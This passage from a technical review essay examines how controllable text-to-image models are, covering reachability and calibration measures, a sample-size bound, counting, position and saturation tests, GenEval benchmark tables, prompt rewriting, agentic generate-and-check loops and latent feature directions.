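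The comparison also favours choosing pictures. A user who dislikes both variations can keep the current picture, so a bad round doesn't leave them with a worse one. In the prompt condition, the last picture counts even if an earlier one was better. Letting those users submit their favourite attempt would have been fairer.

This is a form of latent control without named features. The user moves through the model's latent space by eye, without needing to know which direction makes a tile bluer. But they can't request a bluer tile and have to wait until one appears among the suggestions.

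### Reachable values and calibrated requests

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask which values of a property a user can obtain at all. They borrow their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems through their inputs. A conversation starts from a state $x_0$, such as an opening prompt. The user supplies inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and a measuring function returns a value $y_t$ for the output at turn $t$, such as the number of cars in a picture. The reachable set contains every value that some series of inputs can produce from that start:

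$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : y_t = y \text{ for some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \,\}.$$

The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every start,

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t).$$

Cheng and colleagues accept a value if at least 90% of starting points can reach it. The share of all values that are accepted measures coverage.

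Neither definition requires the output to match the request. If a model produces seven apples when asked for five, and five when asked for seven, both counts are reachable. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately, using the correlation between requested and obtained values and the average absolute difference between them.

Nobody can try every prompt, so they calculate how many random samples are enough. Suppose a count appears with probability at least $p$ when the program draws requests at random. The chance that $m$ independent pictures all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ possible counts, the chance of missing at least one such count is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below an error probability $\delta$ requires

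$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

and the theorem also requires $m \ge N$. For the 21 counts from 0 to 20, with $\delta = p = 0.05$, the calculation is

$$\frac{\ln(0.05/21)}{\ln(0.95)} = \frac{-6.040}{-0.0513} \approx 117.8,$$

so 118 pictures are enough. If none of them contains 13 objects, one can conclude with 95% confidence that random requests produce 13 objects less than 5% of the time.

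The threshold is slightly too high for this task. If requests are spread evenly over the 21 counts, a perfect generator produces each count 4.8% of the time, so the guarantee covers none of them. Lowering $p$ to 1/21 fixes this but raises the number of pictures required to 124. The guarantee also applies only to the prompts used to generate the samples, so a count that never appears with one wording may still appear with another.

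For the counting test, Cheng and colleagues used the prompt "White background. [N] [obj]s." with 80 kinds of everyday object, and counted the objects in the images with an object detector. The best generator, FLUX-s, had a median correlation above 0.9 between requested and obtained counts, but its median error was 3.52 objects. Always drawing ten objects would give an average error of 5.2, and drawing a random number would give 7.0. FLUX-s therefore drew more objects when the requested number was higher, but a user could not rely on getting the exact number.

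Location was harder to control. The researchers prompted the models for an object in one of the four corners or the centre, then checked its position on a 3 × 3 grid. The models tended to put objects in the centre, and put them in the top corners least often. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions, but often not in the one requested.

For saturation, the prompt gave a percentage. FLUX-s and SDXL covered the full range, so by the paper's own definition they can reach every level, although its main text calls saturation uncontrollable. The failure is in calibration. The correlation between requested and resulting saturation was below 0.1, so a request for 80% was hardly more likely to give vivid colours than a request for 20%. The prompt also named no subject, so the saturation could vary with whatever the model drew.

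These image tests all used a blank start, so they measure what is reachable from one starting point. Testing controllability would take many more starting points. With a 10% tolerance and both remaining error settings at 0.05, the paper's second bound requires 57, each with its own sample of images.

### Newer models

Newer generators have overtaken the ones in both studies. FLUX.1-dev, which Vafa and colleagues included in their study, scores 32.5% on GenEval++, whose prompts mostly combine several conditions. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for several later systems, and Huang adds one for GPT-4o. The last two systems in the table are agents, in which a language model looks at each picture and decides what to generate or edit next.

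| System | GenEval++ accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 32.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 77.5% |
| GenClaw, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 87.9% |
| GenRevisit, an agent using Qwen-Image-2512 | 89.3% |

All of these except FLUX.1-dev beat the 46.8% that Janus-Pro reached after Huang's latent repair. Someone who can choose the generator gains more by switching to a newer one than by repairing an old one.

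Prompts that combine conditions remain harder for image models than prompts with a single condition. In Huang's figures, Qwen-Image got 90% of the simple counting prompts right but 50% of those that also specified positions. GPT-4o's score dropped from 67.5% to 60%, a difference of just three prompts.

The older GenEval benchmark scores counting, position and attribute binding (giving each object its own colour) separately. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores for the three older models below. The scores for GPT-Image-2, Qwen-Image-3.0 and Nano Banana Pro come from *WeLM-Image* (2026), and those for SenseNova-U1.5 come from the paper of the same name (2026). All figures are percentages.

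| Model | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 39 | 15 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 73 | 34 | 47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79 | 20 | 47 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.2 | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 82.5 | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 88.4 | 83.3 | 73.8 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 93 | 92 | 81 |

Position has improved most. It was the weakest skill for all three older models, but every newer model in the table places objects correctly at least three quarters of the time.

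The scores are less reliable as a ranking of current models. Nano Banana Pro gets only 50% for attribute binding on GenEval, but *SenseNova-U1.5* reports 97% for the same model's attributes on GenEval2, a newer benchmark that checks each condition with a separate question. The prompts differ, but the gap is so large that GenEval's object detector is probably also rejecting some correct pictures. GenEval also leaves little room for higher scores, since *OmniHarness* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.997.

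*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), an audit of models used to count objects in images, argues that counting scores also depend on which model does the counting. On real photographs, these models returned a number 97.5% of the time when there were 7 to 10 objects and 92.6% of the time when there were 21 to 50.

None of these benchmarks repeats the test of reproducing a model's own picture. The closest is *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), which gave four models 48 prompts describing reference photographs. Nano Banana Pro averaged 84.8 out of 100 and Hunyuan 3.0 averaged 63.3. Scores differed most on a prompt for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, where FLUX.2 scored 93.2 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 3.6. Because the target images were photographs, a low score may mean either that the model cannot produce the image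 or that the prompt failed to obtain it.

### Rewriting the prompt and checking the result

Rewriting a prompt doesn't change which images the generator can produce, so any real improvement must come from closing the steerability gap. By this reasoning, the gap is still large in recent models. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 under strict marking with the original prompts and 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. A smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no improvement.

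Some of that gain probably comes from reasoning rather than better description, because one of the benchmark's categories requires a computation before the model can draw the answer. Rewriting also helps with simpler requests. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports that rewriting raised the model's position score on GenEval2 from 77% to 90% and its counting score from 77% to 83%.

Scores with rewritten prompts can be too high. *Lens* (2026) publishes the instructions for its GenEval rewriter, which receives the benchmark's record of the required objects, counts, colours and positions. The rewriter must follow this record if the prompt disagrees with it, but an ordinary user has no such record to supply.

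Wang and colleagues' results on GenEval2 show how much checking the picture helps. Their agent, GenRevisit, can call a generator or an editing model up to five times, and did so 2.62 times on average. After each call, it receives feedback on every condition in the prompt. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one failed condition lowers it sharply. For example, four conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.58, while their ordinary average is 0.74. All rows below use Qwen-Image-2512 as the generator.

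| Method | Overall | Attributes | Position | Count | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 29.0 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 22.1 |
| Rewritten prompt | 39.8 | 81.1 | 73.8 | 64.0 | 30.3 |
| Untrained agent with feedback | 49.7 | 88.9 | 64.4 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| GenRevisit | 84.3 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 53.9 |

Rewriting prompts raised scores for attributes and position by about 16 points each but didn't improve counting. A rewriter can describe a layout more explicitly, but it can't make a number like "seven" any more explicit. Counting improved when the system could check and correct the picture. On GenEval++, GenRevisit got every simple counting prompt right.

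The GenEval2 result makes GenRevisit look somewhat better than it is. The agent was trained on prompts from the benchmark's training set, and it submits whichever picture scores best on the same kind of measure that the benchmark uses. It also has an editing model, which may be able to produce pictures that the generator alone can't. So not all of its gains can be counted as narrowing the steerability gap.

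### Where a latent control could still help

Better models and automatic prompt rewriting have removed much of the need for a latent control for properties that have a name, such as a colour, a material or a small count. Actions are the main exception, since even GenRevisit scores only 53.9 on them. But none of the latent methods has shown much success with actions either, and Huang changed them only by copying from a donor picture.

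Feature directions are more likely to be useful for continuous adjustment. A user can ask for a slightly more open rose, but "slightly" doesn't specify an amount, and the saturation test shows that giving a number may not help. Newer models may respond to numbers more accurately, but GenEval and its successors don't test this. A feature direction has an adjustable strength, though it would still need calibration, which the experiments on Janus-Pro and D-Scope did not measure. This kind of control would be more useful for properties that no simple operation on pixels can adjust, like the openness of a flower or the age of a face, than for saturation, which any photo editor can change.

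Latent control could also help with pictures that are hard to describe. In Vafa and colleagues' study, choosing among trained variations outperformed prompting most on tile patterns, where it gave about 2.5 times the gain that prompting did.

It is also still difficult to change one thing with a prompt without disturbing the rest. A new prompt redraws the whole picture, and even an editing model can break something that was already right. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this in 200 sessions that were still unsolved after three calls. With two calls left, an agent that always edited the latest picture averaged 50.2, while one that could return to any earlier picture averaged 55.2. *SenseNova-U1.5* addresses the problem in training by scoring each edit on its weakest aspect, and one of those aspects is how well the edit preserves the rest of the picture. A latent edit confined to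 one object can limit unwanted changes in a single pass, although D-Scope's search over ten strengths needed more pictures than GenRevisit's limit of five.
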